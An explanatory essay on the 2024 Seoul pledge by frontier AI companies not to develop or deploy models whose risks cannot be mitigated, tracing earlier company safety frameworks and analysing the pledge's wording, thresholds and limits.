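# The Seoul Pledge Not to Develop or Deploy AI Models Whose Risks Cannot Be Mitigated

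## Before Seoul: the first company promises to pause, 2023 to May 2024

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigations could hold its risks under thresholds set in advance. This promise is the last sentence of the fourth of eight voluntary commitments, which the two governments published as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. The UK government added more names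 on 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts twenty signatories in total.

That one sentence is the Seoul pledge, and it is voluntary. By May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published their own rules for stopping work on a model. Companies and governments were using the pledge's vocabulary of thresholds and mitigations in their documents by the autumn of 2023.

### What a safety framework does

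A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence, or more so. In the summer of 2023 that meant models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A safety framework is the policy a company publishes on how it assesses severe risks from such models and what it does about them. (Some companies call theirs a scaling policy, "scaling" being the trade's word for making models more capable, often by spending more computing power on training.) The frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but the procedure underneath is roughly the same. Take the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon:

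1. The company tests whether the model has the dangerous capability. It tries to get past the model's trained habit of refusing first, since a refusal hides what the model knows.
2. It compares the result with a threshold, the level at which the company has decided that a severe risk would be intolerable unless it does something about it. A threshold stated as something a model can do, such as giving a novice significant help with a known pathogen, is a capability threshold.
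3. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies mitigations, which are measures that lower the risk. It can train the model to refuse, filter what users ask and receive, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.
4. It estimates the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains with the mitigations in place, for instance by having experts try to get round them.
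5. It decides whether to keep training, release the model, or stop.

When a model crosses a threshold, the company must have mitigations ready, and work stops only if they are missing or too weak. Policy writers came to call this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do X, the company will not proceed without Y. In the company frameworks of 2023 and 2024, each company chose X and Y and made the final decision on whether its model had reached X and its safeguards met Y.

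### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first public promises of the period covered testing but not pausing. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the seven companies named in the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which apply only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

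Under the first, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The subjects included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. In other commitments, the companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, guard unreleased weights, and publish test results with each significant release.

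None of the eight commitments requires a company to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model. A company could find in testing that its model gave real help with a weapon, report the finding, release the model anyway, and still have kept every numbered commitment. The preamble includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before the public gets them, but the next sentence defines that duty as testing, external testing, risk assessment and publication, with nothing about what happens after a bad result. The eighth commitment is instead a promise to develop and deploy frontier systems to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

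### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023

Two months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attached a consequence to the tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023, after Anthropic took advice from ARC Evals, now called METR, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that could not have happened without it.

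Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, poses no catastrophic risk. ASL-2 models showed early signs of dangerous knowledge, but it was too unreliable to be of much use. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level and thought its rivals' models at the time belonged there too. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

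Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have containment measures, mostly security for the weights, in place before it trained or stored a model of that level. It had to have deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Both sets were needed because a powerful model can do harm even if Anthropic never uses it, since someone could steal it.

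A test result would trigger a pause. Anthropic promised to test its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique.) It intended the tests to give a warning early, with a sixfold safety buffer before the danger began. If a test first gave a warning at a training scale of 1 and the danger began at 6, a model just below 1 at one check would be just below 4 at the next, still short of the danger. For self-replication, Anthropic gave five sample tasks, one of which was to write a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task by succeeding at least once in ten tries, and reached the warning line by passing half of the tasks.

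What happened next depended on whether the containment measures for the higher level were ready. If they were, Anthropic would switch them on and carry on training. If they were not, it would pause training and look at the evidence again, which could go several ways:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was nowhere near the next level, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and continue.
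- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the earlier tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger.

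This clause is a conditional promise to pause until specified safeguards exist and then resume. Anthropic did not say what would happen if nobody managed to build them. On a plain reading, the pause would continue. The policy's closest equivalent to the "at all" of the Seoul pledge is deleting the weights, which Anthropic considered only for a model that had overshot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the successor to version 1.0, used stronger terms in its introduction, describing the 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

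Training was supposed to stop when a test came back positive, so no particular person had to declare a pause. A Responsible Scaling Officer was to make sure staff followed the policy and report to the board every quarter. The board's main power was over restarting training. In the first two cases above, a pause could end only if the policy was revised, and the board had to approve every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body of the company. This was a real check, but it also let the board change the rule it was supposed to guard.

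In the policy, Anthropic wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had implemented. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Its announcement of the policy was less direct, saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures. People have sometimes quoted that line as though it came from the policy. In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that a pause that ends when the safety problem is solved gives the company a commercial motive to solve it. It hoped that if every leading developer adopted the same rule, they would compete on safety in a "race to the top".

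The policy had one emergency exception. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. An ordinary commercial rival with weak safeguards would not fit this description. AI would also have to be useful in stopping the threat. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

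In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that a model could drop to a lower safety level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it would not count information that had become available through other companies' language models, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom". Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that month, includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

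### The British list of October 2023

Within weeks, the idea appeared in a government document. The UK had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it was hosting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its response, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

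On 27 October, alongside the companies' answers, the UK government published its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine safety processes, and the first, "responsible capability scaling", already uses most of the vocabulary that later appeared at Seoul. A developer would set risk thresholds in advance, specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It would also commit in advance to proceed past a threshold only with particular mitigations. After applying them, it would assess the residual risk, since the mitigations might turn out to be insufficient.

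The paper also says developers should "prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if a model reaches a threshold and the agreed mitigations are not in place. It advises developers to warn customers that they might lose access and to draw up contingency plans to limit the harm to customers if that happens. In the UK government's accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, ministers described companies setting out in advance the level of dangerous capability at which they would slow or pause their work.

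This did not itself oblige any company to stop, though. The government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and that companies themselves were best placed to decide which processes applied to them. A company could adopt none of the processes without breaking a promise, and on pausing, the government asked companies to prepare for it but not to commit to doing it.

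### OpenAI's two ceilings, December 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came next, with a simpler design. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each model's risk in every category as low, medium, high or critical, once without mitigations and once with them. The grade with mitigations is the residual risk.

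For biological and similar weapons, a model graded medium gives meaningful help to experts. A model graded high gives the same help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or lets an expert develop a new kind of threat. A model graded critical could help anyone make a known weapon, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself once connected to the right equipment.

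OpenAI set two limits on this scale. It would deploy a model only if the score after mitigations was medium or lower, and it would develop a model further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI could therefore keep training a model that scored high after mitigations, but could not release it. If the score was still critical after mitigations, OpenAI had to stop making the model more capable, though it could keep working to make it safer. Deployment or development could resume once mitigations had brought the score back within the relevant limit. For models that scored critical before mitigations, OpenAI also asked for dependable evidence that the model would not start on critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions.

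OpenAI's framework could require a pause based on a forecast alone, without a bad test result. In one of its examples, a new prompting technique leads staff to project that a model still in training will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI must then stop training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the score at "high" or below. Anthropic had addressed the same problem, finding out too late, by setting its tests to trigger early.

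The rule was more flexible than the two ceilings suggest. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as a mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still reach selected customers. It also called its definitions of the levels "speculative" and described pausing as the "last resort (but potentially necessary)" option, to come after more targeted measures.

The decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive named. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appointed, would review the evidence and make recommendations, but the framework explicitly let the leadership act without it. The board of directors could reverse a decision. Changes to the framework went through the same channel, so the chief executive could approve a looser rule unless the board stepped in, whereas Anthropic needed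 its board's consent before any change took effect. However, OpenAI's beta framework had no emergency exception and made no allowance for what rivals might do. Its only emergency procedure was a fast track for rapidly rising risks. Both ceilings were still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI restated them in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025).

### Google DeepMind's framework, four days before the pledge

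Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, the Friday before the Seoul summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at the summit. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* hoped that the laboratory had rushed to publish something before the summit and would soon follow it with stronger, more detailed material.

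Google DeepMind (2024) set capability thresholds that it called Critical Capability Levels. Each described the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a particular path. The first set covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind aimed to run "early warning evaluations" each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, with a safety margin to cover the time between evaluations.

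Google DeepMind's stop rule is one sentence long. If a model set off the early warnings before suitable mitigations were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols". That alternative left open whether the company would ever have to stop. Its example of an additional protocol is a more precise early warning test, so a model that failed the coarse test could stay in training while staff built a finer one. The rule was clearly meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without adequate security, or went into use at that level without adequate safeguards.

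An outsider also could not have told when mitigations were ready. Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards. The highest deployment level was meant to make a dangerous capability impossible to reach, but Google DeepMind said that how to achieve this was still an open research problem. It had not yet worked out which levels each critical capability required, and left that to future versions. A hold would therefore have lasted until mitigations reached an "appropriate" level that the company had not publicly specified. Google DeepMind also did not specify in the framework who would order or lift a hold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been more definite on these points.

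Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that a mitigation plan should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks". They called the framework exploratory, thought existing models could not pose the risks it addressed, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Google signed the Seoul pledge four days after the announcement.

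## What the companies agreed to in Seoul in May 2024

Commitment IV, as the UK government published it, leads up to the Seoul pledge in three sentences:

- Companies will "set out explicit processes they intend to follow" when a model "poses risks that meet or exceed the pre-defined thresholds".
- Among these are processes for developing a model further and deploying it "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".
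- "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The condition is that "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

The UK Government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), summarizes the pledge as a promise not to develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This summary is fair, but it omits the thresholds, which determine most of what a company has to do.

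### Reading the sentence

At the start of commitment IV, the companies promise to publish the processes they *intend* to follow. A company that publishes a process and later departs from it has still kept that promise to the letter. In the pledge, at the end of commitment IV, the companies "commit" to act in a certain way. In commitment VI they also promise to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V". This does little to bind them to their intended processes, since they promised only to set those out, but it confirms that in the pledge they were agreeing to a rule of behaviour.

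The pledge overlaps heavily with the "only if" rule just before it. A company that goes ahead only when it judges the residual risk to be below the threshold will already stop when no mitigation gets the risk that low. The pledge turns this description of a process into a direct promise and adds the words "at all".

Under the rule that companies may proceed "only if they assess" that the residual risk is low enough, each company judges its own risk and may proceed even if its assessment is wrong. The pledge lacks this phrase, so one could argue that it depends on whether mitigations can in fact keep the risk down. Somebody still has to determine that, though, and the companies gave the job to nobody else. Under commitment I, they should consider results from outside evaluators and governments "as appropriate". Commitment VIII requires them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part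 in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part. Commitment II refers to risks that "would be deemed intolerable" without saying who decides. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) names the company in its summary, describing the thresholds as marking the risks that each company says would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable.

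**"In the extreme"** probably refers to the end of a sequence in which the company tests the model, applies mitigations, measures again, and stops if nothing has worked. The phrase could instead be an extra condition that limits the pledge to the worst of the risks above the threshold. The press release's wording, "in the most extreme circumstances", slightly supports that reading. But the thresholds already mark severe risks that the company considers intolerable, so an extra condition would exclude some intolerable risks from the pledge, and it would be odd for anyone to have wanted that.

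In ordinary English, a promise not to "develop or deploy" a model is a promise to do neither, but the companies did not define either verb. Deployment clearly includes public release, but it is unclear whether it includes use by a company's own staff. Anthropic's 2023 policy had covered staff use. The UK government had also warned in its October 2023 paper that a high-risk system may do damage if it leaks, is stolen, or "causes harm during internal deployment". Commitment IV does not mention staff use, leaks or theft.

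It is also unclear whether "not deploy" obliges a company to withdraw a model it has already released. Commitment IV applies to a model that "poses" risks at or above the thresholds, with no restriction to unreleased ones, so a company that discovers the danger after release would seem to have to withdraw the model. Some signatories could not do so. In the UK Government press release, Nick Clegg of Meta pointed to the company's "open source model, Llama 3", and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute described her organisation as committed to releasing its language models openly. Anyone can download and keep a model released that way, so the pledge can only be effective for these companies if they apply it before release.

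The words "at all" seem to exclude half measures, such as offering the model only to trusted customers or continuing to train it privately. But restricting access is itself a mitigation. If it counts, a company can nearly always find a mitigation that keeps the risk below the threshold, and the pledge almost never applies. The sensible solution is to apply the test to each activity separately. If no mitigation makes public release tolerable, the company does not release the model, and if no mitigation makes training tolerable, it does not train it. OpenAI's two ceilings of December 2023, one for deployment and one for further development, worked roughly like this. The Seoul text does not require companies to separate the activities, but unless they do, the pledge forbids very little.

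The ban on developing or deploying a model "at all" applies only while mitigations "cannot be applied", so it ends if somebody invents an adequate safeguard. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in the press release as a commitment to halt dangerous models "until they can make them safe". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it more sternly, as "a strong pre-commitment" under which preventing an emergency comes before commercial pressure to deploy. The two descriptions are compatible because the ban is total while it lasts.

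The phrase **"cannot be applied"** is the hardest to interpret. It could mean that adequate mitigations are impossible, that they do not exist yet, or that they exist but cost too much. Security could be an example of the last case. The research institute RAND has defined five security levels for protecting model weights. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025) of the University of Cambridge writes that the highest level would require tighter limits on access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff, which would be quite a change to how AI companies work. A company might well conclude that it could do all this but could not afford to.

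The pledge is stricter if "cannot be applied" includes safeguards that are too costly. If a safeguard costs too much, the company is then in the situation the pledge describes and must not develop or deploy the model. If "cannot" means strictly impossible, the same company falls outside the pledge, because it could apply the safeguard and has merely decided not to. Only the weaker "only if" rule then restricts the model.

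The cost of mitigation could also affect where a company sets its threshold. The UK government had suggested in October 2023 that a developer might accept a risk reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that takes expense into account. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, discusses how far the cost of mitigation should influence the acceptable level of risk, and treats this as an open ethical choice. It also discusses how to weigh harms and benefits. The Seoul text has companies compare the risk with a threshold they have already set, and does not mention cost.

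"Cannot" fits the rest of the document best if it means that mitigations are not yet available. Commitment V requires the companies to keep looking for additional mitigations, which would make little sense if "cannot" meant "never could".

### Thresholds, frontier models and the right to change course

Under Commitment II, each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk. A note at the end allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context "and/or other relevant risk factors", but requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

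The pledge depends on this last requirement more than on anything else in the document. If a company set its threshold at "unacceptable harm to society", no test result could show that a model had reached it, so nothing the company did could break the pledge.

On the last day of the summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Freshfields noted that China was not among them, and that the countries aimed to have proposals ready for the French summit in early 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that as of January 2026 there was still no single authoritative, universally accepted set. Companies that promise to keep risks "below the thresholds" still set those thresholds themselves.

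Thresholds that describe what a model can do raise a further difficulty. Suppose the threshold is that the model can give a novice significant help with a known pathogen. Filters and monitoring make it harder for a novice to get that help, but the underlying model is as capable as before, so these mitigations don't literally bring it back "below" the threshold. The pledge makes sense only if the company also has some measure of residual risk. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. They consider risk thresholds more principled but think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. They recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold and choose the safeguards, and then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

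According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks commonly require either an analysis of the risk that remains after mitigation or a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. For a capability threshold, "below the thresholds" therefore means "with adequate safeguards" in practice, and the company decides what is adequate.

The definition of frontier AI narrows the pledge further. All eight commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The British definition of 2023 compared models with "today's most advanced models". Koessler and colleagues noticed that "today's" had been dropped, which implies that the frontier moves as models improve. Suppose a model crosses its maker's biological threshold in spring, and by autumn several rivals have released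 much more capable models. The spring model no longer matches the most advanced ones, so on a literal reading its maker could then release it without breaking the pledge, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A specialised model for designing proteins would fall outside the definition from the start, because it is not general-purpose.

The preamble states that the companies' approaches to the document's three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because of "the evolving state of the science", and that a company that changes its approach will explain why in public. (The outcomes are that companies manage risk effectively, are accountable for doing so, and are transparent about it.) How much this weakens the pledge depends on what "approach" means. If it means a company's methods of testing and mitigation, the pledge stays fixed while the methods improve. But a parenthesis describes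 the approaches as "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the pledge is in paragraph IV. On that wording, a company could drop the pledge, publish its reasons, and maintain that it was still managing risk effectively by other means.

The broader interpretation is probably better grammatically, but the preamble still requires a company that relies on it to announce the change and give reasons. The only ground for change that the preamble mentions is the state of the science, so a company that abandoned the pledge because it was losing customers would find little support in the wording.

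### The rule and a worked example

With these qualifications, the pledge can be written as a rule. Let $T$ be the threshold for some severe risk and $M$ the set of all mitigations available to the company. Let $R(S)$ be the residual risk once the company has applied some selection $S$ of them. Then:

If $R(S) \geq T$ for every possible selection $S$ from $M$, the company neither develops nor deploys the model.

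The sign is "greater than or equal to" because mitigations must keep the risk *below* the threshold, so a risk exactly at the threshold is too high. If there are several severe risks, a single selection of mitigations must bring each of them below its own threshold. If some selection succeeds, the pledge allows the company to proceed, but under the "only if" rule it must first put those mitigations in place.

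Here is an example with invented numbers. A company decides that it will tolerate less than a 0.1% chance per year that its model leads to a mass-casualty biological attack. It estimates the risk without safeguards at 1% a year. Its best safeguards block 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so a fifth of the risk remains:

1% × (1 − 0.80) = 0.2% a year

The remaining risk of 0.2% is twice the threshold, so the pledge forbids release unless the company has better safeguards. The safeguards must block more than 90% to bring the risk below 0.1%. A second filter that catches half of what the first one misses would raise the total blocked to exactly 90% and lower the risk to exactly 0.1%, which is still too high. If the second filter caught 60% of what the first one misses, the total would be 92% and the risk 0.08%, and the company could release the model.

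The company supplies every number in this calculation, and small changes to them reverse the result. If it estimates the unmitigated risk at 0.4%, the original safeguards reduce the risk to 0.08% and the model passes. The model also passes if the company raises the threshold to 0.3% before the test. The requirement that thresholds be "pre-defined" presumably prevents a company from changing the threshold after seeing the result, but no commitment forbids changing it beforehand.

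Even a company acting in good faith may be unsure whether its risk is below the threshold. Suppose it has added the better filter, and its experts think the safeguards now block between 87% and 97% of attacks. The residual risk is then between 0.03% and 0.13%. The midpoint, 0.08%, is below the threshold, but the upper end is above it. The signatories did not settle whether a company should use the midpoint or the upper end, which in this case determines whether it can release the model.

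Other industries use figures like these. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that a failure preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Under British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in ten thousand and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues found in June 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. If that was right, no signatory could have done the calculation above with its own limits when it signed.

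### Compared with a conditional pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a pause would end once specified safeguards were in place, is the clearest early example of a conditional pause clause:

| | Seoul pledge | Conditional pause clause (Anthropic, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No available mitigations bring the residual risk below the threshold | Tests give a warning before the specified safeguards are ready |
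| What stops | Development and deployment of the model in question | Training of more capable models |
| Duration | Unstated | Until the safeguards are ready |
| Way back | Unstated, though a new mitigation would remove the condition | Put the safeguards in place, or revise the policy with the board's approval |
| Judge | The company | The company, with its board approving revisions |
| Exceptions | None in the sentence, but the preamble lets approaches change for published reasons | An "extreme emergency" |

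The pledge's trigger differs from that of a conditional pause clause more than it appears to. Under a pause clause, work stops if someone checks for a listed safeguard and finds it missing. The pledge takes effect only if a company concludes that no available safeguard would be good enough, which companies rarely have to admit because there is usually another filter to try.

If the company in the example knows how to build safeguards that block 95% of attacks but needs four months to do it, a conditional pause clause requiring those safeguards would stop work for four months. The pledge would do the same if "cannot be applied" means "cannot be applied yet", which would make it a conditional pause in effect. If the phrase means "impossible to apply", the pledge does not apply, and only the company's own intended process keeps the model off the market.

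If nobody knows how to block more than 80%, the pledge and the pause clause both stop the model until someone does. But the pledge covers "a model or system", so the company could shelve this model and start training another the next day, provided it expected the new model's risks to be manageable. Anthropic's clause was aimed at scaling itself, so if the company's safeguards had fallen behind its models, it could not avoid the pause by renaming its next model.

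### What "not develop" can still forbid

A company learns what a model can do mostly by testing it, so by the time it finds that a model is too dangerous to develop, it has already developed the model, at least in part. The company therefore has to make decisions at several stages of the work.

The pledge can forbid a company to start training a model. Applying it at that stage requires a forecast of the model's risks, and the companies did agree in commitment I to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield explains that a forecast could use scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The size and length of a planned run therefore give some indication of how capable the model will be. The content of the data also matters, since a model trained on biological sequences may acquire biological skills that could be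 used for medicine or weapons. Belfield thinks companies should have such predictions anyway to fulfil their other Seoul commitments. He suggests that they share some of these predictions before a run begins, either publicly or with their home governments, including whether they expect the model to approach a threshold. He accepts that perfect prediction is impossible and that "surprises can happen".

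The signatories did not agree on how likely an unmitigable risk must be before a company has to call off a training run. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that the finished model will pose a risk that no safeguard can bring below the threshold. Read literally, the pledge permits the run, because it is not yet true that mitigations cannot keep the risk down. Companies also develop safeguards during and after training, so a company that lacks them at the start can reasonably expect to have them by the end. The pledge clearly forbids a run only when the company expects both a dangerous model and no adequate safeguards. OpenAI's beta framework had gone further by letting a forecast alone stop training.

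The "only if" rule covers developing a model *further*, so it suits training well, because a company can stop training partway. Under commitment II, companies also monitor how close a model is to breaching a threshold. In October 2023, the UK government had also recommended deliberately low buffer thresholds that would trigger action before a model reached the dangerous level. The signatories agreed to the monitoring but were not required to set a buffer, so a company could comply by monitoring a model as it approached the threshold and acting only once it got there.

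Once a model has been trained, the pledge can prevent less. The company can still refrain from releasing the model, training it further on specialised data, or connecting it to tools that would make it more capable, but the weights already exist and someone could steal them. The British paper had recommended assessing risks before development for this reason. Unlike Anthropic's 2023 policy, the pledge does not require the company to lock down the weights or consider deleting them, unless one argues that keeping a dangerous model counts as developing it. The pledge also does not prevent the company from using what it learned to build a better successor, which would be a different model with its own assessment.

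The ban on development is strongest before a training run starts, when the company has the least evidence about the model. If the company declines to forecast the model's risks, or forecasts them optimistically, the pledge will normally act only as a ban on release.

### The silence about competitors

The pledge has no competitor clause, meaning a provision that lets a company relax its safeguards or drop a pause because of what other developers do. Suppose the company in the example is stuck at a residual risk of 0.2%, and a rival releases a model with no safeguards and a risk of 1%. The pledge has no exception that would let the company release its own model in response. None of the company representatives quoted in the UK Government press release mentioned this situation or halting a model. They talked about best practice, transparency and keeping up with the science.

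The silence can be read to mean that the duty is unconditional. Other parts of the document include explicit qualifications. Commitment VII requires transparency "except insofar as" it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and "as appropriate" appears repeatedly. The pledge has no such qualification, and the words "at all" suggest that none was intended. The thresholds also concern risks "posed by a model or system". This wording describes absolute risk, the danger of the model in itself, rather than marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other developers' models already pose. If a company has declared a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe intolerable, its model still poses that risk when a rival is reckless. Freshfields restated the pledge without any exception two days after the announcement.

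The other reading is that the companies left the question open. Under commitment I, risk assessments should consider the "context" in which a company develops and deploys a model, and that plausibly includes other available models. If attackers can already use the rival's unprotected model, a second, better protected one may add little to the total danger. One signatory, Anthropic, also came to Seoul with an exception already in its policy. The exception originally covered only an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy, published within months of Seoul, extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces this history and argues that the exception made all of the company's commitments conditional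 in principle. If the pledge was unconditional, Anthropic's policy conflicted with it on the day of signing, at least for emergencies, and the announcement records no objection from either government.

The unconditional reading fits the wording of the sentence better. The conditional reading has to find an exception in general words such as "context", although the document spells out its other exceptions in full. But the sentence takes its thresholds from commitment II, which lets a company use any "relevant risk factors" it likes. A company can therefore define intolerable risk as the risk its model adds to those already in the world. It would then keep the pledge word for word, but what the pledge forbids would depend on what its rivals do. Meta later wrote a threshold of this type. It promised to stop development if mitigations failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable"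 a threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this threshold for measuring risk against existing capabilities instead of absolute harm.

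## Why critics doubted the pledge would ever bind

Yoshua Bengio raised the main doubt about the pledge while endorsing it. In the UK Government press release, he welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and called it an important step towards an international regime for governing AI, but said this voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

Other commentators that month were harsher. Some of their objections were to faults in the text that better drafting could have fixed. Others were predictions that companies would not stop when they could not mitigate a model's risks, whatever the text required.

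### The "kill switch"

Some news reports described a pledge that the companies had not made. Sloan's (2024) Fortune article, *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, had a headline promising protection from "Terminator-style risks". The next day, Firstpost ran *AI Seoul Summit* (Das, 2024) under a headline saying that Google, OpenAI and others would "add a 'kill switch' to AI". According to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*, companies that could not mitigate intolerable risks would "have to hit the kill switch". The Associated Press' *AI companies pledge to develop tech safely at AI summit* (2024) described the companies as "pulling the plug".

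The companies promised not to develop or deploy certain models, a decision they would make themselves. None of the eight commitments mentions a kill switch, a device that shuts down a machine while it is running. The companies did not promise to build any means of shutting down a model, including one that a government could operate.

Sloan's article is more careful than its headline. It describes the "kill switch" as a policy of halting development, and points out that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and did not cover competitors who had not signed. Sloan and ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* both quote the pledge in full, including the condition about mitigations, but their own summaries describe companies stopping once a model passes a threshold. Under the pledge, a company may carry on if its safeguards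 bring the risk back down. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, simplified the pledge further in a remark quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. She said that companies were setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", and mentioned neither mitigations nor development.

### Faults in the text

Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, told the Guardian it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose voluntarily what to do about it (reported in Jackson, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit*, TechRepublic). She wanted regulation, and institutions that could draw the line "from the perspective of the people affected".

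This describes the text accurately, including the freedom it leaves companies to raise a threshold before a test. The text does not indicate whether companies would use that freedom.

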